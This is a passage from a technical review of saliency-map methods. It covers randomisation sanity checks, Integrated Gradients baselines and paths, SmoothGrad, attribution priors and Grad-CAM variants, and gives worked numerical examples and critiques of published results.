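The argument about noise weakens the evidence in favour of the gradient and undermines rankings based on SSIM. But noise cannot make two maps look alike, so it cannot explain why guided backpropagation's maps stay identical when the last layer is random. Anyone defending a method that fails the test has to explain why its maps should stay similar.

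### What random upper layers leave in place

Binder and colleagues offer three such reasons, all based on the fact that the cascade randomises layers from the output down, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of its steps.

A faithful map should give a score near zero to any pixel that the lower layers ignore, both before and after the upper layers are randomised. The network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the upper layers, which are randomised. If φ does not depend on a pixel, neither does f, whatever g is. Binder and colleagues illustrated this by randomising VGG-16 above its twelfth layer with five sets of random weights. In the LRP maps, the outline of a fish and the edge of a golf hole remained prominent, while the surface of a lake and the grass remained unimportant.

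Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose that a unit receives a group L of strong activations and a group S of weak ones, that every strong activation is at least K times as large as every weak one, and that the new weights are normally distributed around zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group matches or exceeds it is at most

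1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(|L| / |S|)),

where |L| and |S| are the numbers of activations in the groups. With equal numbers and K = 10, this is about 3 per cent. With four times as many weak activations as strong ones, it is about 6 per cent. The new weights change the unit's output, but the same inputs still dominate it.

The proof covers a single unit, and it extends from activations to maps only if the saliency method gives larger scores to inputs with larger contributions. Binder and colleagues prove this property for gradient times input, the αβ-rule of LRP and Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total. Guided backpropagation lacks the property because the gradient it passes to an input depends on the weight, not the size of the activation. The theorem therefore helps explain why LRP maps are stable, but the stability of guided backpropagation maps needs a different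 explanation, such as the one by Nie and colleagues.

Skip connections are the third reason. In a ResNet, a block of layers adds its result to its own input, so the input is passed on unchanged even if the block's weights are random. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the output of a ResNet-34 and compared the scores of all 1,000 classes before and after. The scores were clearly correlated, so the network still computed much the same thing. The LRP map hardly changed either. They split the map into two parts and found that the part from the skip connection was practically the same as before, while only the weaker part from the random weights was different.

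In that experiment a stable map is correct, and an entirely new one would be less faithful. The argument is weaker when the random layer computes the class scores, because that layer has no skip connection around it and random weights make the score for "gazelle" an arbitrary mixture of features. Blank regions can rightly stay blank and the animal can stay visible, but the features that count for and against the class should change. Binder and his co-authors themselves say the mismatch is particularly strong for absolute scores. They give good reasons to expect some similarity after randomisation, but not identical maps.

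### Hiding pixels instead of randomising weights

If the checks underrate smooth maps, those maps might do better in a test that does not alter the network. Binder and colleagues ran such a test on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. They took the 30 regions with the highest average score in each map and replaced them, one after another, with the same regions from a blurred copy of the image. After each replacement they recorded the predicted probability. A good map should give high scores to the regions whose replacement lowers the probability fastest.

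Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This ranking held for regions 8 and 15 pixels wide, and was almost the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test on the same networks.

Five of the six researchers had also written the paper that introduced LRP. That is a reason to look for other explanations of the result, though it doesn't invalidate the experiment.

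The blurring may explain this result. It removes a region's edges and texture but keeps its colours, so it does the most damage where the image has fine detail. A guided map partly copies that detail, so it could highlight the regions most damaged by blurring without containing any information about how the network reached its decision. The comparison did not include an edge detector, which would have helped to settle the question. The test also follows only one prediction per image, so it does not penalise a map that looks the same for every class. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that partly blurred images are somewhat implausible inputs, and that altering the images in another way would give different measurements.

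The two kinds of test thus measure different properties of a map. A guided map may be good at finding regions that the network needs but unable to show why those regions favour one class over another.

Binder and his co-authors recommend keeping the randomisation test, but only as a pass-or-fail check of whether randomisation affects the map at all, not as a way to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest measuring the change only at pixels to which the lower layers respond, or leaving out the part of a map that comes through skip connections. Both ideas would require adjustments for each architecture, and the original test is attractive partly because it does not need them.

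How much a pass-or-fail randomisation test can show depends on which layers are randomised. Guided backpropagation passes when the whole network is randomised but fails when only the last layer is. Any report of the test therefore needs to state which layers were randomised, and a single verdict on a method leaves out the most useful part of the result.

### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Two of the four had worked with Binder on the earlier criticism. Their "smooth" version addresses noise by averaging the maps of N slightly different copies of the image before comparing them:

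q = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ , (1/N) Σᵢ êᵢ ).

Here eᵢ is the map of the i-th noisy copy from the trained network, êᵢ is the map of the same copy from the partly random one, and ρ is a similarity score such as SSIM. The results changed a lot as N rose to 50 and little after that, so the researchers recommend 50 copies. They also reversed the cascade to start at the layer nearest the image, so that trained feature detectors do not remain until the end.

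The smooth version can test how much of the gradient's advantage comes from noise. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging raised the similarity scores of the gradient-based methods, as Binder and colleagues would predict, while those of guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP barely changed. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Unless a good deal of noise remained after averaging, most of the difference between methods must have another cause.

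Averaging takes 50 times as many maps and makes the gradient hard to distinguish from SmoothGrad, which is itself an average over noisy copies of the input. Hedström and her co-authors also point out that noise may be a real property of a method. People who use the plain gradient see this noise, so a test that first removes it assesses a different map from the one they use.

The "efficient" version does without a similarity score. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

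q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e), with ξ(e) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the pixel scores, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in the i-th bin. It is low if most pixels have similar scores and high if the scores spread evenly over the bins. With four bins, a map whose shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94. If randomisation spreads the scores evenly, the entropy rises to 1.39 and q is 0.47. The reasoning is that a random network gives less certain predictions, so a faithful map of it should be less orderly.

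Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on photographs, digits and pictures of clothing. Under the efficient version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the original result. No method came first on every task. The researchers also included maps of pure noise, which correctly ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings still finished slightly ahead of LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

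The efficient version measures something different from the original test, so its ranking does not correct the old one. A histogram ignores where the pixels are. If randomisation moved every bright spot to another part of the image without changing its brightness, the map would look very different, but q would still be 0. A map that kept its outline but became grainier would get a positive score. The gradient is at a disadvantage because its map of the trained network is already disorderly, so its entropy has less room to rise.

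To see if the repairs make the test more reliable, the researchers checked whether its output stayed stable under small disturbances of the images or weights and changed under large ones. They combined the results of these checks into a score from 0 to 1. In all 16 combinations of dataset, network and group of methods, at least one repaired version scored better than the original. But the best score was only 0.740, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. This is modest evidence that the repairs make the test more consistent, though it cannot show that the ranking is right, since a test can consistently measure the wrong thing.

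Every method's output changed to some degree when the network was randomised, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass if the check is pass-or-fail. In that form, the check rules out very little, since an edge detector would fail it but no method in common use would.

### The tests in 2026

Recent papers show that the result still depends on the choice of measure. *qZACH-ViT*, from July 2026, compared its classifier's built-in map with other methods under full randomisation on 28 medical images, four from each of seven datasets. One of the other methods was RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes.

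| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Measured by cosine similarity, Integrated Gradients is the method most sensitive to the weights and RISE is hardly sensitive at all. The order reverses when sensitivity is measured by how much the top regions overlap before and after randomisation. RISE's overlap is about 0.10, the level expected by chance, while that of Integrated Gradients is more than twice as high. The paper describes Integrated Gradients as the most sensitive method on all its measures, but its own rank and overlap figures contradict this. If the baseline was dark, multiplying by the input could explain the remaining overlap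 for Integrated Gradients, because it favours the same bright regions before and after randomisation.

The overlap is the more relevant figure for someone who wants to know which parts of a scan mattered most, but 28 images are too few to rank the methods reliably.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) replaces the cascade with a test that gives new random weights to ten randomly chosen layers. It measures "degradation", which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after. The test used 32 photographs of cats and dogs for each of three training runs. For a ResNet-50 trained only on these photographs, the degradation was 0.848 for the gradient, 0.713 for Integrated Gradients and 0.593 for Grad-CAM. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the figures were 0.998, 0.994 and 0.904.

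Cedro and Chlebus conclude that pretraining makes maps depend more on the learned weights. They may be right, and the pattern is the same for all the methods they tried, but several of the older objections apply to this design. Because they take the absolute correlation, a map with all its signs reversed would count as unchanged. Grad-CAM had the lowest degradation on every network in the comparison, as one would expect from a smooth, coarse map whether or not it is less faithful. They also chose layers at random, so one cannot tell whether a map ignores the layer that computes the class scores. Ten layers are about half of a ResNet-18 but a tenth of a ResNet-101, so the figures for networks of different depths are hard to compare.

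The same paper includes a second check, which leaves the network intact, shuffles the image's pixels, and measures the distance between the maps for the original and shuffled images. For the gradient, this distance rose from 0.003 without pretraining to 0.082 with it. The maps from most gradient-based methods changed little on most networks. A map that barely changes after shuffling would be worrying, but a large change is no evidence of faithfulness to the network, because an edge detector's output would also change completely.

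## Baselines, input multiplication and averaging

Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all use exact derivatives, unlike guided backpropagation and LRP, which alter the backward rules. The first three shape the map in other ways. Gradient times input multiplies the derivatives by the image, Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline input, and SmoothGrad averages over many noisy copies of the image.

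### Why the image shows through

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls gradient times input a reasonable starting point because people who debug linear models routinely inspect the products of weights and feature values.

Multiplying the gradient by the input keeps the outline of the image in the saliency map, a drawback already visible in the sanity checks. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this without using a network. They multiplied the same ImageNet photograph by two unrelated random vectors, and the photograph dominated both products.

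A row of four pixels with the values (8, 8, 1, 1) shows the effect of multiplying by the input. Multiplying the pixels by the random "derivatives" (0.5, −1, 0.8, −0.6) gives (4, −8, 0.8, −0.6), and multiplying them by (−0.9, 0.7, −0.4, 1) gives (−7.2, 5.6, −0.4, 1). The absolute values of the two random vectors have a rank correlation of −0.6, but those of the products have one of +0.6, because the two bright pixels have the largest absolute scores in both cases. With the signs kept, the two products rank the pixels in opposite orders. In general, if the derivatives are random with mean zero and standard deviation s, the score of pixel i, with value xᵢ, has standard deviation s·|xᵢ|, so the typical size of the scores follows the pattern of the image.

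Gradient times input has a hidden baseline, which is the image that the programmer's pixel coding represents as all zeros. The choice of which colour counts as zero is an external prior, though the input image itself is not. Some programs code pixels from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and others from −1 to 1, which makes mid-grey the zero. A black pixel always scores zero under the first coding but usually doesn't under the second, even if the networks using the two codings give the same output for every picture.

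### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and his co-authors started from a different problem, saturation. Their example is the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both give x a score of zero, although setting x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0.

Integrated Gradients avoids this by collecting derivatives along the whole straight line from a baseline input x′ to the image x:

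IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a baseline of 0, the derivative in the example is 1 on the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the difference of 2 between the input and the baseline gives 1, the full change in the output.

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. At each point on the line, multiplying each pixel's derivative by the rate at which that pixel changes, then summing over the pixels, gives the rate at which the output changes. Integrating that rate along the line gives the total change. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. Sundararajan and colleagues advise comparing the scores' total with F(x) − F(x′) and adding points if the two don't match.

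In the small network at (2, 1), the black baseline (0, 0) gives class A the map (−2, 3), the same as gradient times input. With this baseline, the two methods agree in any ReLU network without bias terms, because dimming the whole image by a constant factor doesn't switch any ReLU on or off. With the baseline (0, 1), the line from the baseline to the input crosses the boundary x₁ = x₂ halfway, and the derivative for x₁ is −2 before the boundary and −1 after it. x₁ therefore gets 2 · (−1.5) = −3, and x₂ gets zero. The −3 equals the change in the class A score, which falls from 4 to 1 when x₁ goes from 0 to 2.

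### One input and three baselines

A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so it isolates the effect of the baseline. Let f = 3x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are pixels with 0 as black and 1 as white, and let the input be (0, 1).

| Baseline | Map | Change in f | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 − 0 = 1 | Why is the score higher than for a black image? |
| White, (1, 1) | (−3, 0) | 1 − 4 = −3 | Why is the score lower than for a white image? |
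| Mean over uniformly random images | (−1.5, 0.5) | 1 − 2 = −1 | Why is the score lower than for a typical random image? |

Each map adds up to the correct total and is correct for its own baseline. But a heatmap of the absolute values would mark only x₂ with the black baseline and only x₁ with the white one. Someone who saw one of these heatmaps without knowing the baseline could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which pixel matters.

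In their paper on sanity checks, Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly give the map of a linear model as the difference from the baseline times w/2. The correct map is the difference times w, because the derivative equals w at every point on the line. Their derivation has an extra factor of α inside the integral. With the black baseline, their formula gives (0, 0.5), which adds up to half the change in f. The error doesn't affect their argument, because halving every score changes neither the ranking of the pixels nor the rescaled picture.

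### Choosing a baseline for photographs

Sundararajan et al. recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. A near-zero output is not enough, because an imperceptible change to a photograph of a microscope could reduce its "elephant" score to zero, and traces of the microscope might then appear in the map. A black image and random noise both meet these conditions, and they note that black may give cleaner edges. Cleaner edges would make the map look better, but they have no bearing on its faithfulness.

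With a black baseline, a saliency map can miss black pixels that matter to the prediction. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show a map for "killer whale" that leaves out the black parts of the whale. They compare this to a medical model in which zero stands for a missing blood sugar reading. A true reading of zero would mean the patient was dying, yet it would get a score of zero.

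They also found that the output for the correct class rose steeply near the black end of the line and then flattened, so the largest contributions came from very dim versions of the photograph. A map with a black baseline therefore depends heavily on how the network behaves on very dim images, which is probably not what most users have in mind.

Their alternatives have drawbacks of their own:

- The maximum distance baseline sets every pixel to the value furthest from its own. No pixel gets zero automatically, but the baseline is a kind of negative of the image and so contains a great deal of information about it.
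- A blurred copy of the image removes detail but keeps the broad colours. It favours fine texture, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred.
- Uniform noise has no preferred colour, but some of its pixels will match the image by chance. Averaging over many noise images reduces this problem.
- Images from the training set are realistic, but a single one would bring in its own objects, so this option also needs an average.

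Sturmfels and colleagues tested the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images by replacing the highest-scoring pixels and recording how far the class score fell. They did not name a best baseline, but training images and uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. Any such test has to replace pixels with something, and it may favour the baseline that uses the same replacement. When they replaced a whole box around the map's centre of mass, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the image.

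### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, developed the version that averages over training images. Their method, expected gradients, draws a random training image x′ and a random point α on the line for each sample:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ].

The scores add up to the difference between the output for x and the average output for the training data. The question is then why the output is higher or lower for this image than for a typical one, which is closer to what people usually ask.

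Erion and colleagues compared methods on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of how the output changes when high-scoring features are kept or removed. Expected gradients came first on 17 of them, and a binomial test gave p = 0.000072. This overstates the evidence, because the test treats 18 related measures on the same data as independent trials. The margins over Integrated Gradients were also small. On one measure, expected gradients scored 3.731 and Integrated Gradients 3.667, while the plain gradient scored 0.096 and random attributions 0.033. On measures that ignored signs, the gradient was much closer, at 0.838 against 0.906. It probably did worse when signs counted because a derivative gives the direction in which a feature acts, but not whether this input's value is above or below normal.

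Expected gradients revealed a shortcut in a small experiment by Sturmfels and his co-authors. They altered MNIST so that the brightness of a patch in the top left corner encoded the digit's label, and trained a network to over 99 per cent accuracy. The expected gradients maps marked the corner, while the output of a smoothed edge detector traced the digit and looked far more sensible. Removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it. Although expected gradients uses the training images as an external prior, its map was more faithful than the edge detector's.

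However, with the same number of samples, the total of the scores converges more slowly than for Integrated Gradients. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) add in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* that the method often overrates irrelevant background. Some of that background may well be relevant to the comparison, since a green lawn differs from the average training image even if the network would have recognised the bird against any background. *GANMEX* instead compares one class with another, using baselines from a generative network. It describes the choice of baseline as usually an afterthought and attributes the survival of maps under randomisation to single-colour baselines. Multiplying by the difference from the baseline would leave traces of the image with other baselines too, so a better baseline is unlikely to remove the problem completely.

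### Changing the path

The straight-line path is also a choice, and another path can give a different map. In the small network, going from (0, 0) to (2, 1) by raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives class A the map (−2, 3), the same as the straight line. Raising x₂ first gives (−3, 4). Both maps add up to the score of 1, but they divide it differently because the gradient changes where x₁ = x₂.

Sundararajan and his co-authors prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that have equal values and play identical roles. But for the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the straight line gives all the credit to x₁, while averaging the two paths that change one input at a time gives each input half. They acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

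*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that uses the network's derivatives to choose the path. For one photograph, the researchers found that the output barely changed over the last 70 per cent of the straight line, yet the derivatives for individual pixels stayed large. These contributions cancel in the total but not at each pixel, which leaves speckle. At each step, the method therefore moves only the tenth of the pixels with the smallest derivatives towards their final values. In the small network, this rule raises x₁ before x₂, because their derivatives are −1 and 3 respectively. Such a path can move far from the straight line, so the researchers sometimes force it back at fixed points, called anchors.

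The table shows how well the maps agreed with human annotations of the object or disease, for an ImageNet classifier and for a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retina photographs. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | ImageNet, black baseline | ImageNet, black and white | ImageNet, two random | Retina, black baseline | Retina, black and white | Retina, two random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
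| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.722 | 0.619 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.704 | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.792 |

The integration path that worked best on photographs of objects was close to useless on retinal images, where changing the path mattered more than changing the baseline. An edge detector scored 0.643 on the retinal images and 0.610 on ImageNet, not far below Integrated Gradients on ImageNet. These scores measure location, so they are weak evidence about faithfulness.

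Kapishnikov and colleagues also ran a test without annotations. They showed the network only the highlighted regions and recorded how quickly its confidence recovered. On the same ImageNet network, the score rose from 0.499 for Integrated Gradients to 0.546 with the guided path and 20 anchors, which suggests a real but modest gain. The path depends on the network, but the rule behind it relies on a human judgement that large derivatives along the path are noise.

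Blur Integrated Gradients replaces the line with a sequence of images from a completely blurred copy to the sharp original. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, chose blurring because it destroys features without creating new ones. A path from random noise can create spurious features, as it seemed to do for a photograph of a starfish. In another example, a network classified a container as "eggnog". Blur Integrated Gradients marked the packaging label, while Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients marked the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without that label as "water jug", which supports the blur map in this case.

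The blurred image is in effect the baseline in Xu and colleagues' method, although they say it needs none, and someone still has to decide how much blur counts as no information. The path from blurred to sharp also affects the map. As the blur decreases, each pixel changes at a rate given by the Laplacian of the blurred image, and the method multiplies the network's derivatives by this rate. Because the Laplacian responds to edges, random derivatives would tend to leave the picture's edges visible, just as they would leave its bright areas visible in gradient times input.

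New paths keep appearing. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) continues the idea of moving from coarse structure to fine detail.

### SmoothGrad

When SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of N noisy copies of an image, the result is

SG(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∂S(x + gᵢ)/∂x, with each gᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The derivative of an average equals the average of the derivatives. With many samples, SmoothGrad therefore approaches the exact gradient of S_σ(x) = E[S(x + g)]. The averaging blurs the network's function rather than the image, so each image gets the average score of its noisy neighbours.

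In the small network, the gradient for class A jumps from (−1, 3) to (−2, 4) at the boundary x₁ = x₂. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 removes this jump, giving about (−1.47, 3.47) at (1.01, 1) and (−1.53, 3.53) at (0.99, 1). Each map now describes the average effect of small changes around the input. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns its weights unchanged.

The noise width σ determines which changes count as small. As σ approaches zero, the map approaches the raw gradient. When σ is very large, the map describes how the network responds to pictures that are mostly noise. SmoothGrad also assumes that pixels vary independently, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike. Sturmfels and his co-authors suggest that this assumption may be why the maps look smooth, because a network can't use one pixel to stand in for its neighbours when each has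 its own noise.

SmoothGrad hides the disagreement between the maps it averages. Near the boundary, the derivative for x₁ is −1 in about half the noisy copies and −2 in the rest, so the average is about −1.5, which is not the derivative in any of them. A variant called VarGrad displays the variance of the noisy maps instead, here about 0.25 for each input. The variance would reveal an unstable explanation, but it is zero everywhere in a linear model, so it cannot replace the average.

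SmoothGrad is faithful to the blurred function, so it suits questions about input changes roughly the size of the noise, but not about imperceptible ones. The averaging removes the original function's response to changes that small.

SmoothGrad with input multiplication can give a very different map from expected gradients with noisy copies of the image as baselines, although the formulas look alike and Sturmfels and his co-authors describe the two methods as quite similar. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (0, 1), SmoothGrad times input gives (0, 1) on average, while expected gradients gives (0, 0) because the baselines scatter evenly around the image and their differences from it cancel. An average over baselines is therefore informative only if the baselines differ from the image in a way the user cares about.

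### The defence of baselines

The defence of Integrated Gradients is that this kind of explanation always involves a comparison. Sundararajan and his co-authors point out that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly imagine what would have happened without it. A baseline makes that alternative explicit. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat the baseline as the answer to "compared to what?" and ask researchers to report it with the heatmap.

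This is a good defence, because users can inspect a stated baseline in a way that they can't inspect a backward rule. They can replace a black baseline with a white one and see which parts of the map change. They can also display the average gradient separately from the difference between image and baseline, which shows how much of the map comes from the multiplication. Once the baseline and path are fixed, Integrated Gradients, like the plain gradient, is guaranteed to give identical maps for networks with identical outputs. LRP and DeepLIFT don't have this guarantee.

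But the stated comparison may not be a sensible one. A black image may not be a neutral baseline, because the network may have learned that dark pictures tend to show night scenes. Most of the images along the path look unlike anything in the training set, so their gradients may be a poor guide to the network's normal behaviour. Completeness doesn't rule out these problems. It constrains only the total attribution, so dividing the change in output equally among all the pixels would also satisfy it.

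Another objection is that a published heatmap rarely shows its baseline, so in practice someone who tries several can keep the one with the most attractive result. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. When explanations disagree this much, an undisclosed choice can determine the conclusion. The baseline is a legitimate part of the question only if the person choosing it decides on the question before seeing the map.

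### Priors trained into the network

A prior can also be applied during training, which changes the network itself. Suppose someone believes two neighbouring pixels should matter equally to f = 3x₁ + x₂. Smoothing the gradient map changes it from (3, 1) to (2, 2), which is incorrect because raising x₁ by 1 still raises f by 3. Training could instead penalise unequal weights until the function became 2x₁ + 2x₂, whose gradient is (2, 2) without smoothing.

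Erion and his co-authors call such a penalty an attribution prior. They minimised the usual training loss plus λ·Ω, where Ω adds up the differences between the expected gradients scores of neighbouring pixels:

Ω = Σ |φᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − φᵢ,ⱼ| + |φᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − φᵢ,ⱼ|.

One random baseline per image in each training step was enough, because the errors average out over many steps. The resulting networks' maps were visibly smoother, without any smoothing applied afterwards.

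The new networks also behaved differently. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy on clean images fell from 0.93 to 0.85, but at high levels of added noise they were more than twice as accurate as the ordinary networks. Penalising the plain gradient in the same way did not make networks this robust. Part of the large loss in accuracy comes from a generous limit, which allowed accuracy to drop by up to 10 per cent. With a limit of 1 per cent, the gain in robustness was modest. Still, the changes in accuracy and robustness show that the prior altered the function, so a map of these networks would be unfaithful if it did not show the smoothness.

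In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to models that answer questions about images. They used 8,080 questions with human-drawn boxes around the relevant part of the picture. During reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded for correct answers, the right format, and the share of its saliency map that fell inside the box. The map, which is not a gradient, adds up each image patch's direct contributions to the scores of the generated words through the attention layers, and drops the negative ones.

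On test images, the map's highest point fell inside the box 24.49 per cent of the time for the original model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and 38.63 per cent after training. A comparison model trained without the saliency reward reached 32.58 per cent, so less than half of the improvement seems to come from the reward. The model trained with the reward also beat the comparison model by an average of 1.5 per cent on nine question-answering benchmarks, which suggests that the reward improved the model's answers as well as its maps.

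Gong and colleagues treat agreement with the boxes as a measure of faithfulness. It is safer to say that agreement measures whether the model meets the trainers' expectations, and only if the map is itself faithful. The reward applies to the map, so training could increase the reward by moving direct contributions into the boxes while information from outside them still reached the answer indirectly. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their map leaves out indirect contributions, which they consider minor.

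They did check the map against the model's behaviour by deleting the highest-scoring pixels. With 5 per cent of the pixels gone, the model's normalised log-likelihood for its own captions fell to 70.96 per cent, compared with 76.42 per cent for the next best method. But they ran this test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before the saliency training. Rewarding a model for its map could weaken the link between the map and the answer, so the test would need repeating on the trained model. If hiding the box then damaged the answers more than before training, the model would have learned to rely on that part of the picture.

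## Sharpening coarse maps: constraints, upsampling and CAMERAS

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad score the pixels directly. Grad-CAM scores a late layer, where the features separate the classes well but the grid is very coarse, and then stretches the result to the image's size. Searching for the decisive pixels can give finer maps, but only with explicit constraints on the answer. CAMERAS, whose inventors object to external priors, is an attempt to get a fine map without such constraints.

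### Grad-CAM's formula and its coarse grid

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of channels. Channel k is a grid of activations Aₖ(i, j), which record how strongly one feature appears at each position. Grad-CAM gives every channel a single weight, the average derivative of the class score S over the Z positions of the grid, and adds up the weighted channels:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ).

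Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted to keep only the features that raise the class score, and they thought negative positions probably belonged to other classes. Without it, the maps sometimes marked more than the desired class and located objects less accurately. Localization accuracy is judged by agreement with labelled objects, so using it to justify the ReLU already builds in an expectation of what a good map looks like.

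In a ResNet, the last convolutional grid is 7 by 7 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the network supplies 49 values for 50,176 pixels. Bilinear interpolation fills in the rest by taking weighted averages of the nearest grid values. Each cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so the map may show that a dog's head mattered but not whether it was the eye or the ear.

Stretching the grid also assumes that a cell's value belongs to the pixels beneath it. In a deep network, that value depends on a much larger region, often the whole image. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, accept the stretching because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. This is usually reasonable, but no calculation on the network being explained confirms it.

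### One weight for a whole channel

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, so it cannot represent a feature that counts towards a class in one part of the image but is irrelevant in another. Suppose a channel has the activations (3, 3) at a left and a right position, and the final layer multiplies them by 2 and 0. The class score is 6, all of it from the left. The average derivative is 1, so Grad-CAM gives (3, 3) and highlights the right position as strongly as the left, even though the right contributes nothing to the score.

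Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative before adding up the channels. In the example, this gives (6, 0). They proved that for any network whose convolutional layers lead into one fully connected layer, these products are the exact contributions to the class score, apart from the bias. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM's shapes were often bigger and rounder than HiResCAM's. So some of Grad-CAM's pleasing smoothness comes from averaging the derivatives, before any upsampling.

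Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network in which this error is easy to detect. They modified VGG-16 so that its last grid was 14 by 14, and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the lowest nine rows to the next layer. A strip 54 pixels high at the bottom of the image does not feed into the remaining rows, so it cannot affect any score. The network still had the correct label among its top five for 87.0 per cent of images.

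They then showed it images with two objects of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the invisible strip. Grad-CAM and most of its relatives highlighted a large portion of the strip. For a simpler network with random weights and more than 20 filters, they proved that Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image contains some activity, even if the output ignores that region. Grad-CAM passes the usual randomisation checks, so those checks miss this failure.

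The error does not occur in networks such as ResNet-50, which average each channel over the whole grid and then apply one fully connected layer. If the layer's weight for channel k is wₖ, the derivative is wₖ/Z at every position, so averaging the derivatives does not change them. Draelos and Carin show that, for these networks, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and the older method CAM, which uses the weights wₖ directly, give identical maps after rescaling.

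### Why earlier layers do not help much

Earlier layers have finer grids, but when Rebuffi and colleagues computed Grad-CAM at different layers of ResNet-50, the maps at most layers did worse in the pointing game than always pointing at the centre of the image. They attribute this to class insensitivity. When they trained a linear classifier on each layer's features, its accuracy generally rose with depth, so early features contain little information about the class. For example, a channel that responds to fur is active on both a cat and a dog, and Grad-CAM applies the same weight to both animals, so it cannot distinguish them.

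NormGrad, which Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2019), in *NormGrad*, had introduced a year earlier, keeps the derivatives separate. Let xᵤ be the list of activations at position u and gᵤ the list of their derivatives. The gradient of the weights in a 1 by 1 convolution is the sum of gᵤxᵤᵀ over all positions, and the size of each term is

mᵤ = ‖gᵤ‖ · ‖xᵤ‖.

A NormGrad map therefore shows how much each position would contribute to changing the weights in a training step. It gives detailed maps at early layers, but it uses only the lengths of gᵤ and xᵤ and ignores their directions. Suppose the activations are (2, 0) at a cat and (0, 2) at a dog, and the derivatives for "cat" are (1, −1) at both positions. NormGrad scores both animals 2.8, while Grad-CAM gives the cat 2 and the dog 0. In a network that ends in global averaging, Grad-CAM equals NormGrad times the cosine between gᵤ and xᵤ, which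 carries the information about the class, with negative cosines set to zero.

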